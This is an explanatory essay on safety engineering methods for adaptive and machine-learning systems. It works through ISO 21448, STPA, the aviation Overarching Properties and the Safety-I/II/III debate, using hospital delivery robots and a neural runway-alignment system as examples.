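For problems of this kind, carmakers use ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

A functional insufficiency is a gap in what the engineers specified or a limit on what the equipment can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of software that plans a car's path, lists short radar range, limited computing power and limited steering as examples of equipment limits. An insufficiency leads to a hazard only in particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions.

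If the specification for the hospital robots requires them to give way to anyone who is walking, but nobody considered a patient who has fallen, the problem is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification does cover fallen patients but the robot's sensor sits too high to detect one, the problem is a performance insufficiency. In both cases the triggering condition is a patient on the floor. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its terms also fit the Warsaw accident. The engineers' definition of "on the ground" was insufficient, and a fast landing on a flooded runway triggered the hazard.

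ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For the robots, they might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a robot meets a porter in a wide corridor. | Area 2: a robot meets a bed in a narrow corridor, and neither can pass. |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the robots find an empty service corridor that nobody has told the engineers about. | Area 3: sunlight on a wet floor blinds the sensor, and nobody has noticed. |

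Engineers start by searching systematically for insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them. They test the hazardous scenarios they find, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate until those scenarios move from area 2 to area 1. They look for area 3 scenarios by simulating or driving in varied conditions. Each one they find moves to area 2, where they can work on it. They can never show that area 3 is empty, so *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the final task as showing that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets criteria set for the project.

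Some of this search is now automatic. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates room layouts with features such as clutter, hidden objects and narrow passages, and runs navigation software through them in a simulator. If the software breaks a safety boundary, the system flags an area 3 scenario for engineers to address. Otherwise, the layout counts as known and safe, but that label is reliable only if the boundaries cover the relevant harms. A simulator that measures only the distance to walls and people would pass a layout in which the robots queue across a fire exit.

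Rare scenarios are also easy to miss. If sunlight blinds a robot on one trip in 10,000, and trips are independent, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 test trips will never include it. After 30,000 trips, the chance is still about 5%. More trips at night would not help. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes several better ways to search for such scenarios, but one of the studies covers only junctions. Another approach in the review, the Safety Shell, is designed on the assumption that some scenarios will stay unknown. It runs several driving systems side by side, each with its own model of the surroundings, so that they are less likely to share a weakness. This takes a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

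Under this scheme, engineers first ask whether a scenario is hazardous and whether they know about it. The robots' harmless shortcut goes into area 4 before anyone notices it and area 1 afterwards, whether or not anybody planned it. The braking delay at Warsaw would have belonged in area 3, and nobody would have had to decide whether it was intended. For systems that often do things their designers did not specify, this is a better starting point than the strict rule.

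Which standard engineers apply depends partly on whether they classify a problem as a malfunction. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies from faults because they need different remedies, but criticises the extra work of keeping two sets of analyses consistent. Sensor noise is hard to place in either category. A noisy reading is normal for a working sensor, yet it can undermine a safety concept written under ISO 26262, and the paper reports finding no way to validate such a concept with that standard's own methods. It also describes ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn an acceptable level of risk for a whole car into targets for its parts.

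### STPA and the robot fleet

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for these hazards before they have a vehicle to test. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, accidents happen when a system is not kept within its safety constraints. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact dangerously.

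In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) ask which component failed when an aircraft slid off a wet runway into a small hill because its thrust reversers would not open. They do not name the aircraft, but the details match Warsaw. They ask the same question about the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

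STPA has four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, then list the hazards that could lead to them. For the delivery fleet, the losses might be injury to a person and delayed treatment. The hazards might be a robot too close to a moving person, robots blocking an evacuation route, and an urgent specimen stuck in transit.

In the second step they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Hospital managers set priorities for the fleet controller, the software that assigns jobs and routes. The fleet controller sends commands to the robots, and the robots send back their positions. The diagram should also include the porters, the lift controller and the fire alarm, because any of them can affect where the robots end up.

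The third step is to go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Analysts consider what happens if a controller gives the command, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. For the command "stop", they might write:

| Command "stop" | Unsafe example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A bed comes round a corner and the robot keeps moving. | Too close to a person |
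| Given | The robot stops in front of a fire exit. | Blocked evacuation route |
| Too late | The robot stops after entering a corridor that is too narrow for it and a bed. | Blocked evacuation route |
| Lasts too long | Robots stay where they are after the fire alarm sounds. | Blocked evacuation route |

The table includes stopping among the actions that can be dangerous. An engineer who thinks of "stop" as the safe state may never consider the second and fourth rows. The designers of the A320 had a similar problem, since keeping the spoilers retracted is safe in the air but dangerous on a short runway.

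In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. Suppose the fire alarm sends all the lifts to the ground floor and holds them there. The fleet controller has no connection to the alarm, so it treats the lifts as busy and tells the robots to wait. They wait beside a fire exit, and after a few minutes their queue blocks it. Every component has followed its specification. The analysts could then require that the alarm be connected to the fleet controller and that robots clear every exit when the alarm sounds.

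A HAZOP team might also have found the blocked exit, as the earlier example with the guide word "as well as" showed, but the control diagram makes the missing connection easier to see. Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are not neutral judges, and a longer list of scenarios may still omit the one that causes the next accident. Their more persuasive evidence is that, in some cases, analysts who had not heard about an accident found its cause with STPA but not with the other methods.

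### Systems that adapt or learn

In the fleet example, the rules that choose the routes can themselves create hazards. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended the method to cover this. They divide an adaptive system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors conditions and changes the first part's settings. They then add a step in which analysts classify each kind of adaptation:

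- Type 0 does not affect any safety function.
- Type I chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II also uses a fixed set, but each option is safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check before it switches.
- Type III uses options that engineers could not list or show to be safe beforehand, so the system has to assess them during operation.

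A fleet that chose among ten approved routes, some only for use at night, would be Type II, while the fleet that invents its own routes is Type III. Analysts use the type to identify what else could go wrong. For Type II, they have to ask what happens if the clock is wrong and the robots take a night route at noon. For Type III, they also have to ask whether the system will fall back to a safe configuration in time. Even Type 0 systems need checking, because software that only collects measurements could use so much processor time that a critical task runs late.

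Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater of their own and two example systems from the research literature:

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario, the underwater vehicle correctly detects that a sensor has slowed down. The designers wanted it to adapt to such changes by adjusting its speed, but its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it picks a faster speed and records bad data.

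The case studies show that analysts can apply the method to quite different systems. Diemert and Weber didn't test whether it finds more than ordinary STPA or whether two teams would get similar results. They recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action because there were too many possible combinations.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for machine learning and applied it to three projects. A Dutch team was developing a model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and a Canadian team was developing one to set insulin doses without a person in the loop. The third was artists' use of image generators to plan videos. The researchers found that STPA's four steps worked with few changes, and they wrote PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guide for people with no training in safety engineering.

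The first step changed the most. The losses included a baby's death, a doctor's reputation and patients' privacy for the sepsis warning, and creativity and diversity for the image generators. Rismani and colleagues concluded that analysts cannot reuse one list of losses and hazards for all AI systems, because the lists depend so much on where people use each system.

The unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor decisions by designers or users, and breakdowns in communication. The last two can occur while the model works as intended. For example, a doctor who does not understand why the sepsis alarm went off might order the wrong test. The analysts also found that developers often had no way to report problems to the people who assembled the training data. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed this. However, the lead author carried out the analyses,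 and only four graduate students tried an early draft of the guide, so it is unclear how well others could use it.

### Can analysts list the hazards in advance?

Harel (2026) objects in *STPD* that STPA still relies on engineers to identify dangerous scenarios during design. He thinks this no longer works for systems that change in use, because the number of possible states grows exponentially and the parts can develop inconsistent models of the situation. In one of his examples, soldiers in Kandahar in 2001 changed the battery in a GPS unit, which restarted in a different mode and replaced the target's coordinates with its own. Every device worked, but the unit's mode no longer matched what the soldiers were doing.

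Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and that the system check continually whether all its parts are in the same one. If it cannot recognise the situation, it should switch to a safe mode that permits only cautious actions. This would probably have helped at Kandahar. But designers still have to choose the scenarios in advance, so a milder version of the original problem remains. They also have to know which actions are cautious, and stopping isn't cautious when a robot is in front of a fire exit.

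A defender of STPA could reply that hazards can stay the same even when behaviour changes. However often the water heater adjusts its settings, its one hazard is still water that is too hot. In Diemert and Weber's three systems, the number of hazards rose only from one to three, while the number of scenarios rose from 12 to 60. The reply also deals with much of Harel's point about exponential growth. If each of 40 robots can be in any of 500 places, the fleet has about 10¹⁰⁸ possible arrangements, too many to analyse. But a runtime monitor needs only 40 position checks to detect whether any robot is in front of an exit, whichever routes the fleet has learned.

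The reply is weaker when the surroundings change. If building work changes the evacuation routes, the rule "Robots must not block an evacuation route" still holds, but a monitor with the old map will check the wrong doors. Engineers with a correct list of hazards must also decide how to balance them. Everyone who worked on the A320 presumably knew that spoilers can be dangerous in the air and that an aircraft has to slow down after landing. The hard part was deciding how much weight on the wheels should count as a landing, which required them to consider a fast, banked touchdown on a flooded runway.

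New behaviour can also create a hazard that the analysts did not list. Suppose the fleet finds a quick route from an isolation ward to a ward for transplant patients. The analysts had identified the loss, harm to a patient, from the start, but they may not have listed "robot carries infection between wards" as a hazard if the robots had always used separate corridors. Losses therefore change less than hazards, which change less than routes. The hospital could reasonably let the robots change routes within corridors that the analysts had already considered, and ask for a new analysis before the robots entered any others.

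## Can unintended behaviour be accepted if it is harmless?

When the hospital robots find a shortcut through an empty service corridor, they do something that nobody specified but that leaves no one worse off. Under the strict rule, engineers must treat the route as unsafe until they have assessed it, but the rule does not define what the assessment must show before the robots may keep using it. An international working group of aviation specialists, supported by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed an answer in three statements called the Overarching Properties. One of them, Innocuity, allows a product to contain things that nobody asked for if they do not make it unsafe.

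### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

As Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, the working group assumes that a product is suitable for an aircraft if it has all three properties:

- Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". In other words, the engineers have written down the right thing.
- Correctness means that, under "foreseeable operating conditions", "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior". The product does what the engineers wrote down.
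- Innocuity applies to "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior". Each such part must have "no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour is everything the people with a say in the design want the product to do or not do, including constraints from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those wishes, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the thing that needs approval. An unacceptable impact is "an impact that compromises the safety assessment".

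This last definition determines which extra behaviour is allowed. The safety assessment for the hospital fleet might depend on robots keeping exits clear and giving way to beds. If they still do both when using the shortcut, they may keep using it, even though no requirement mentions the corridor. They may not use it if it leaves them queuing across a fire exit. Under Innocuity, engineers ask whether the shortcut is unsafe, whereas those who believe that a product should do nothing extra would ask only whether a requirement calls for it.

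Holloway gives two reasons for tolerating extras. First, manufacturers often build new products from existing components and do not need everything in them. For example, a robot maker might buy a warehouse drive unit that can also weigh parcels. Second, developers write derived requirements for their own choices, and Innocuity is a further check that these cause no safety problems.

The assessment has to cover the whole product, because an unneeded part that is harmless by itself can be dangerous in combination with the rest. Suppose the weighing function makes a robot pause for three seconds whenever its load shifts. The pause is harmless in a corridor, but the bump at the entrance to a lift could shift the load and stop the robot between the doors. An engineer who examined only the weighing function would probably miss the problem.

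Innocuity would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because the A320's braking logic contained nothing beyond what its specification required. In Holloway's terms, the logic had Correctness but lacked Intent, because its definition of "on the ground" was inadequate. Engineers therefore need Innocuity as well as the other two properties.

### Are the properties new?

The work began with an FAA workshop in December 2015, where participants from industry and government tried to condense the objectives in existing standards into a short list, first called "meta-objectives". The group presented three properties in Texas in September 2016, and Holloway reports that reactions ranged from anger to eagerness to start. The group then spent two years trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. It found weaknesses in the criteria through case studies, so it decided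 instead to ask each manufacturer for an explicit argument, backed by evidence. The group settled the present text in April 2019. Holloway describes the properties as an optional path alongside standards such as DO-178C, and says that his document is not official guidance.

Daw and Holloway (2025), in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, call the properties "a novel expression of well-established principles". They say standards in aviation and elsewhere already aim for a product that is specified properly, does everything it should and will "do nothing it is not supposed to do". This is a fair description of where Intent and Correctness come from, but it fits Innocuity less well. The old principle, as they word it, forbids harmless extras that Innocuity would allow, such as a routine left over from an earlier product. Their claim is more convincing about the reason for the old rule, since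 engineers objected to extras mainly because extras might be unsafe.

Daw and Holloway also look for the properties in other industries' standards, and match Innocuity with ISO 21448, which covers hazards in cars that work as designed. That match is doubtful. In the earlier example of the fallen patient, the robots lack Intent if their specification overlooks such patients, and lack Correctness if their sensors sit too high to detect them. Neither problem comes from a part the requirements did not call for.

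*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects on more practical grounds that the properties are too abstract to be "an actionable and complete means of compliance", so somebody has to refine them for each kind of product. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets engineers use the properties for technologies that have no agreed standard. They accept that this makes approval harder to negotiate. Under an established standard, a manufacturer and a regulator discuss how to meet objectives that experts have already agreed, whereas a manufacturer using the Overarching Properties must also propose and defend the objectives.

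Nobody has proved that the three properties are enough. Holloway reports that since 2016 the group had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and that nobody had done so by 2019. He calls this suggestive, and notes that nobody has proved the existing standards sufficient either. However, the challenge is harder to win than it sounds. The properties require a safety assessment but do not cover how to perform one, so if the assessors overlook a hazard, a defender of the properties can say that the product never had Intent.

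### A drone and a battery monitor

*Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (Daw, Beecher and colleagues, 2021) works through an Innocuity argument for a model that a drone's collision-avoidance software uses to predict how the drone will move. The model has to run quickly on board, so it approximates a slower, more accurate model on the ground.

The team first assumed that the software did nothing beyond its requirements, then looked for reasons to doubt this. Developers might have left known defects in the release, and their approximations might make the calculations unstable. The team turned these doubts into premises. Engineers write requirements to deal with known side effects and test for others, and safety assessors judge whether any that remain are acceptable.

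The last premise is that the software avoids common sources of unintended behaviour, which the team lists as including machine learning. Daw and colleagues considered the argument valid without this premise and included it mainly to help reviewers. But it shows how much easier it is to argue for Innocuity when engineers can choose a technology they understand. Somebody who wants approval for a neural network has to make the argument without this premise.

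Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, attempted this for a battery health monitor. The battery powers a flight recorder for several minutes if the aircraft's normal supply fails. One neural network estimates how far the battery has aged, and another estimates how much charge it has left. Their estimates could reduce unnecessary charging and discharging cycles, so the battery would need maintenance less often.

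The training data came from four lithium-ion batteries that NASA had repeatedly charged and discharged in a laboratory until they lost about 30% of their capacity. The team trained the ageing network on three of the batteries and the charge network on only one. They used the laboratory discharges as a stand-in for discharges on an aircraft.

According to Daw and Holloway, the project established Innocuity, meaning that the monitor's unrequired behaviour would not compromise safety. The project could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of limits in how well the data represented real use, so the engineers could not fully show that the monitor would do its job. Even a small component can therefore be shown to be harmless without being fully shown to do what was intended. The monitor would still not qualify for approval, because Holloway requires all three properties.

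The result supports only limited conclusions about neural networks. The monitor's failure conditions were minor, so the system needed only level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C sets any objectives. Its Innocuity probably depended more on its small role in the aircraft than on what the engineers knew about the networks.

Daw and Holloway also do not explain how the project established Innocuity without Correctness. In the 2023 version of the argument, assessors had to identify every way a network could fail with an unacceptable impact, and the network's requirements had to deal with each one. This works only if the network meets its requirements, so Innocuity depended on Correctness. Paul and colleagues called this approach an "ad-hoc solution". The later result must have had some other support, perhaps from protection outside the networks.

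### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft pointing along the centre of the runway after it touches down. The FAA published the study in July 2026 without adopting it as policy. The researchers, who work at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, assume that the system needs level A assurance because its failure could be catastrophic.

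The system works in four steps:

1. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway.
2. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, where a filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data.
3. A neural network in each unit estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing.
4. The flight management system receives all three sets of estimates and decides on a correction, which the autopilot carries out.

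A pilot can override the autopilot in one version, while the other has nobody to intervene.

The networks' task is narrow, and the example network is small. It reduces each photograph to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares and produces two numbers, a position and an angle. Its makers trained it on 179,327 flight-simulator images, all from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft on one runway. On test images, its average squared error for position and angle combined was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night.

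Paul and colleagues then list failure conditions at three levels of the system:

| Level | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft cannot complete a safe landing. |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft cannot complete a safe landing. |
| Perception units | Loss of all correction data | The flight management system may not be able to work out a path. |
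| Perception units | Dangerously misleading data | The flight management system may choose the wrong path. |
| Neural network | Lack of robustness | Slight noise or tilt in an image leads to a wrong estimate. |
| Neural network | Unfamiliar input | The filter rejects images from, say, a recalibrated camera, and the network produces nothing. |

The authors rate all four conditions at the upper two levels as catastrophic. They describe the list as representative, not complete.

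A network can also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that is new to it. Paul and colleagues consider this "acceptable" for an AI model, because nobody expects such models to be right every time. But they still count it as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure higher up in the system. They therefore classify the network's errors by their possible effects on the aircraft, whether or not the network is working as its designers expected.

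The paper addresses the lack of robustness by requiring the training data to include all known variations in the images, apart from deliberate attacks. This cannot help with unknown variations. A single unit also cannot recognise an error caused by one, because it can only compare its answer with its training.

### The argument for Innocuity

Engineers cannot always find unrequired behaviour in a neural network by tracing its parts to requirements. The runway network does not have separate sections for handling the centre line and shadows. The same learned numbers contribute to many answers, so an engineer cannot simply pick out the unrequired parts and check that they are harmless.

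Paul and colleagues instead examine everything that the whole component might do to the aircraft. Their argument has two premises:

1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Requirements deal with each of those conditions, either in the component itself or in the equipment that receives its output.

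The conclusion follows by contradiction. If some part of the network could have an unacceptable impact, its behaviour would be a failure condition. The assessment would have identified it, and a requirement would have addressed it. So no such part can exist, and the engineers never have to identify which parts are extra.

The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the first premise. In a footnote, the paper concedes that for non-deterministic systems in real-world surroundings it is "hard to mathematically prove" that a list of failure conditions is complete. A trained network normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so most of the uncertainty here comes from the runway, the weather and the camera. Testing every possible image is infeasible. Even if each of the 128 squares could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible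 images, and the makers tested 26,396. Most of the possible images would look nothing like a runway, but nobody has a simple rule for listing the ones that do. The paper also leaves open how to define an abnormal image well enough to design the filter.

Unlike the premise in the battery study, the second premise also allows protection outside the component. In the runway system, the flight management system must report that it cannot determine the aircraft's position when all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues offer this as a simple illustration and say there are other ways to catch such errors.

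The table below shows what the rule would do if the aircraft were 2 metres right of the centre line, assuming "disagree" means no two inputs match.

| Estimates from the three units | Does the rule report a failure? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m, 2 m, 2 m | No | Nothing |
| 2 m, 2 m, 7 m | No | The flight management system has to ignore the odd one out. |
| 2 m, 5 m, 9 m | Yes, after 10 cycles | The aircraft has no reliable position in the meantime. |
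| 2 m, 7 m, 7 m | No | The majority is wrong. |
| 7 m, 7 m, 7 m | No | Nothing reveals the error. |

The requirement does not specify how far apart two estimates must be to count as disagreeing. A narrow tolerance would cause false alarms, and a wide one would hide real errors. The requirement also does not specify the length of a cycle. An aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would travel 50 metres before the report at ten cycles per second, and 500 metres at one. If two units happened to agree in the ninth cycle, the count would start again.

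Agreement is good evidence only if the units tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each unit gives a badly wrong estimate in one landing out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one landing out of a billion. But if 1% of each unit's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as darkness, they will be wrong together in at least one landing out of 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. Their estimates may well be similar enough to pass the rule's check. The example network's poor results at night suggest that a shared cause is realistic, particularly if all three units use networks trained on the same images. A better check might compare the networks with something that works differently, such as satellite navigation.

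When the rule works, the system reports that it has lost its position instead of giving an incorrect estimate. The report does not steer the aircraft, and the authors rate loss of steering as catastrophic, as they do incorrect steering. A pilot might be able to take over in time. In the version without a pilot, the report is useful only if some other system can bring the aircraft to a safe stop.

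### Does this bring back the strict rule?

In one respect it does, because engineers still have to show that unexplained behaviour is harmless, and they need strong evidence when the failure would be catastrophic. If they took the first premise literally and accepted only proof that their list of failure conditions was complete, they might never approve a neural network for a task like this one. The result would be much the same as banning extras.

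But the engineers no longer have to explain every unintended behaviour. The runway network passes only two numbers to the rest of the aircraft, and the flight management system can receive each one late, wrong or not at all. These three failures cover even causes that nobody has thought of, because a 5-metre error has the same effect whether it comes from a shadow, a dirty lens or some oddity in the training. If a separate system could recognise every dangerous error in time and respond safely, the engineers would not need to know what caused it.

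Most of the burden of proof therefore falls on the surrounding system. Paul and colleagues expect engineers to approve the conventional equipment under existing standards and to use the Overarching Properties only for the neural network. Engineers can show that the network has Innocuity by showing that suitable requirements exist for the equipment that receives its output, but somebody else must then show that the equipment meets them. Like Harper's advice from 2000 to isolate AI behind conventional interlocks, this arrangement works only if the conventional equipment can detect wrong answers.

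Moving the burden to the surrounding system is reasonable where that system can carry it. This is easier for a battery monitor with minor failure conditions than for a network that steers an aircraft after landing. It is also easier for a collision-avoidance network that imitates a table of advice engineers have already validated, because they can check the network's answers against the table. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), Daw and Holloway report that the assurance argument for this network combines formal verification with safety nets during operation. The steering network has no such reference while the aircraft is rolling, and Paul and colleagues leave open how to detect its failures reliably at that point.

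The hospital fleet is harder still, because the robots can affect people wherever they go. Read literally, Innocuity also has a gap when behaviour emerges from many parts. Robots can queue in front of a fire exit even if every part involved, including the motors, maps and route-finding software, is required. Daw and colleagues summarise Innocuity as the "safety of unintended behavior", which would cover the queue, but the formal definition refers only to parts. An engineer could close the gap by recording "robots must not block exits" as a requirement, so that the queue would violate Correctness, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

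The runway study covers only networks that engineers train before deployment, using examples with known answers. Even within those limits, its level A goes beyond current plans for a standard. In August 2025, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft for machine learning that excluded systems that adapt and went no higher than level C for aircraft. Holloway requires a product to have the properties at the end of its development, when somebody seeks approval, though he expects manufacturers would probably have to show later that it still has them. This kind of argument is difficult to make for a fleet that learns a new route in June, because its engineers must either show then that the safety assessment still holds, or have shown beforehand that it would hold for every route the robots could learn.

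## Is variation in performance a danger or a source of safety?

The methods described so far require engineers to account for behaviour that departs from the specification, even if they end up accepting it. Since the early 2000s, researchers in resilience engineering have argued that small departures from the plan often keep a system safe. Most of their examples involve people at work. If a hospital porter finds a lift out of order, she takes another route without asking anybody, and the patient still arrives on time. If the same argument holds for machines, the robot fleet's changes of route might help keep it safe.

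### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes two ideas of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for whatever failed and fix it or add a barrier. Under Safety-II, a system is safe if as many things as possible go right, so investigators also need to know how ordinary work succeeds. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators following Safety-I focus on the one failure rather than the 9,999 successes.

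Hollnagel and his co-authors think that good and bad outcomes in human work have the same origins. Safety-I, according to them, assumes that a system either works or has failed, and that the two kinds of outcome therefore have different origins. But instructions never cover every situation, and staff, time and equipment run short, so people adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate and nearly always work, but occasionally the same kind of adjustment ends badly. For example, a nurse who interrupts one task for a more urgent one usually helps both patients, but occasionally she forgets to go back to the first.

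Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that managers cannot prevent failures by eliminating variation, because that would eliminate successes too. They imagine an emergency department whose staff had to read and apply all fifty pages of a guideline whenever somebody came in with a headache, which would leave almost no time for treating patients. They still want to keep many Safety-I methods, and they accept that people need to adjust less in aviation or manufacturing than in hospitals.

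This is a good argument against removing all variation, but a weaker one against removing some of it. A hospital can require one standard concentration for a dangerous drug and still let doctors decide which patients need it.

### How harmless variations combine

To study everyday variation, Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). As Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, explains, analysts first describe the activities, or functions, that make up the work. They then consider how the output of each function might vary, look for variations that could affect one another, and recommend ways to manage them. They can describe a function by six aspects:

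- Input: what starts the function or what it transforms.
- Output: what it produces.
- Precondition: what must be true before it starts.
- Resource: what it needs or uses up.
- Control: what guides it, such as a plan or an instruction.
- Time: when it has to happen or how long it may take.

In a hypothetical ward, a doctor revises prescriptions on a morning round, a robot brings a bottle of medicine and a nurse measures out the dose. The bottle's arrival is the input that starts the nurse's task, and the prescription is the control. The doctor usually revises the prescription by 9:45 but is sometimes ten minutes late. The robot usually arrives at 10:00 but is sometimes ten minutes early.

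| Doctor revises the prescription | Robot arrives | Dose the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| 9:45 | 10:00 | New |
| 9:45 | 9:50 | New |
| 9:55 | 10:00 | New |
| 9:55 | 9:50 | Old |

Each variation is harmless by itself, but together they lead to the wrong dose. Hollnagel calls this effect functional resonance, after the physical resonance in which small, well-timed pushes produce a large swing. An analyst who wrote down the six aspects of the nurse's task might notice that it had no precondition. If the nurse had to check that the doctor had finished, she would wait five minutes and give the new dose. In Hollnagel's terms, her check would dampen the variation.

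How often the wrong dose occurs depends on whether the two variations are connected. If each happens on one morning in ten, independently of the other, they coincide on one morning in 100. But the robot might be early because the doctors are still on the wards and have left the lifts free. In that case, the two could coincide on as many as one morning in ten. FRAM could help analysts find the connection but would not give them these figures, because it is mainly qualitative.

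Unless they have reason to think otherwise, analysts using FRAM assume that technology does not vary significantly. They expect people to vary quickly and widely, and organisations slowly but widely. Somebody who applied the assumption about technology to the robot would expect it to arrive at 10:00 every day and would miss the bottom row of the table. *A FRAM GLOSSARY*, the method's official glossary, defends the assumption by arguing that technical components either work or fail, and that software only makes this harder to see. That describes a valve reasonably well, but not a robot that arrives ten minutes early with every component working.

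### The duty to design hazards out

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, agree that people often have to bend rules to keep work moving. When workers protest by following every regulation to the letter, work slows or stops. But the three engineers worry that designers who expect operators to cope with whatever happens will have less reason to analyse what could go wrong or to pay for protection against it. Skipping these steps saves money immediately, which appeals to managers with tight budgets, but hazards that an analysis would have found turn up later as surprises.

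They also separate variation in hardware from variation in human work. When blacksmiths forged nuts and bolts individually, each nut fitted a particular bolt. Joseph Whitworth's standard threads made them interchangeable in the 19th century, and engineers have since controlled hardware through precise specifications and manufacturing. Employers try to control people through selection, training and procedures, with less success, but they also need some of the variation because no procedure covers everything.

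Ale and colleagues are wary of machines that still work but not as intended. Suppose a mechanic replaces a broken part with one that does not match the specification. The machine runs, but the engineers know less about it than before, because they can't be sure that the new part will wear out at the same rate or that the old inspection schedule still makes sense.

Their most serious example is the 1977 runway collision of two airliners in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. They list several conditions that airlines considered routine, including diversion to a small airport, a large difference in experience between pilots, controllers with limited English and take-off in poor visibility. Accepting these conditions helped airlines keep their flights moving. Hollnagel could use the same accident to illustrate functional resonance, but Ale and his co-authors conclude that people should reduce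 variation as far as possible.

But to decide which variations to reduce, they need to know about ordinary flights as well as accidents. Suppose the pilots differed greatly in experience in 60% of accidents. That would be alarming if such crews flew 20% of all flights, but not if they flew 60%. Ale and his co-authors call this the "denominator problem". They recommend searching complete operating records, including those of uneventful days, for combinations of conditions that lead towards danger. This recommendation is closer to Safety-II than their conclusion suggests.

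### Safety-III

In *Safety III*, Nancy Leveson (2020), who developed STPA, objects to both sides of Hollnagel's contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. She calls Safety-I a strawman, because engineers have looked for hazards before accidents happen for at least 70 years, and she calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". Methods such as HAZOP support her account of engineering practice. But Hollnagel and his co-authors include risk assessment in Safety-I, so their description is less of a strawman than she suggests.

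Her objection to the words "go right" is harder to answer. A chemical plant might meet its production quota more often, so that more things "go right", while also releasing more toxic waste. Counting successes is a poor measure of safety unless somebody first decides which losses to prevent.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from success. If staff skip a step in a procedure and nothing goes wrong, they may decide that the step is unnecessary. Leveson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that operators had used hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The causes included a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked.

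Leveson later restated her alternative for health care in a second paper, also called *Safety-III*. Engineers should design the whole system so that people can vary their work without creating a hazard, and so that it stays safe if somebody goes beyond the safe boundaries. Some variation has no place at all, such as random variation in a car's brakes. People can recover from a hazard only if the design lets them do three things:

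1. Recognise that the hazard exists.
2. Get accurate information about the system while there is still time to act.
3. Intervene effectively.

In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but they needed that equipment, and no amount of adaptability could make up for its location.

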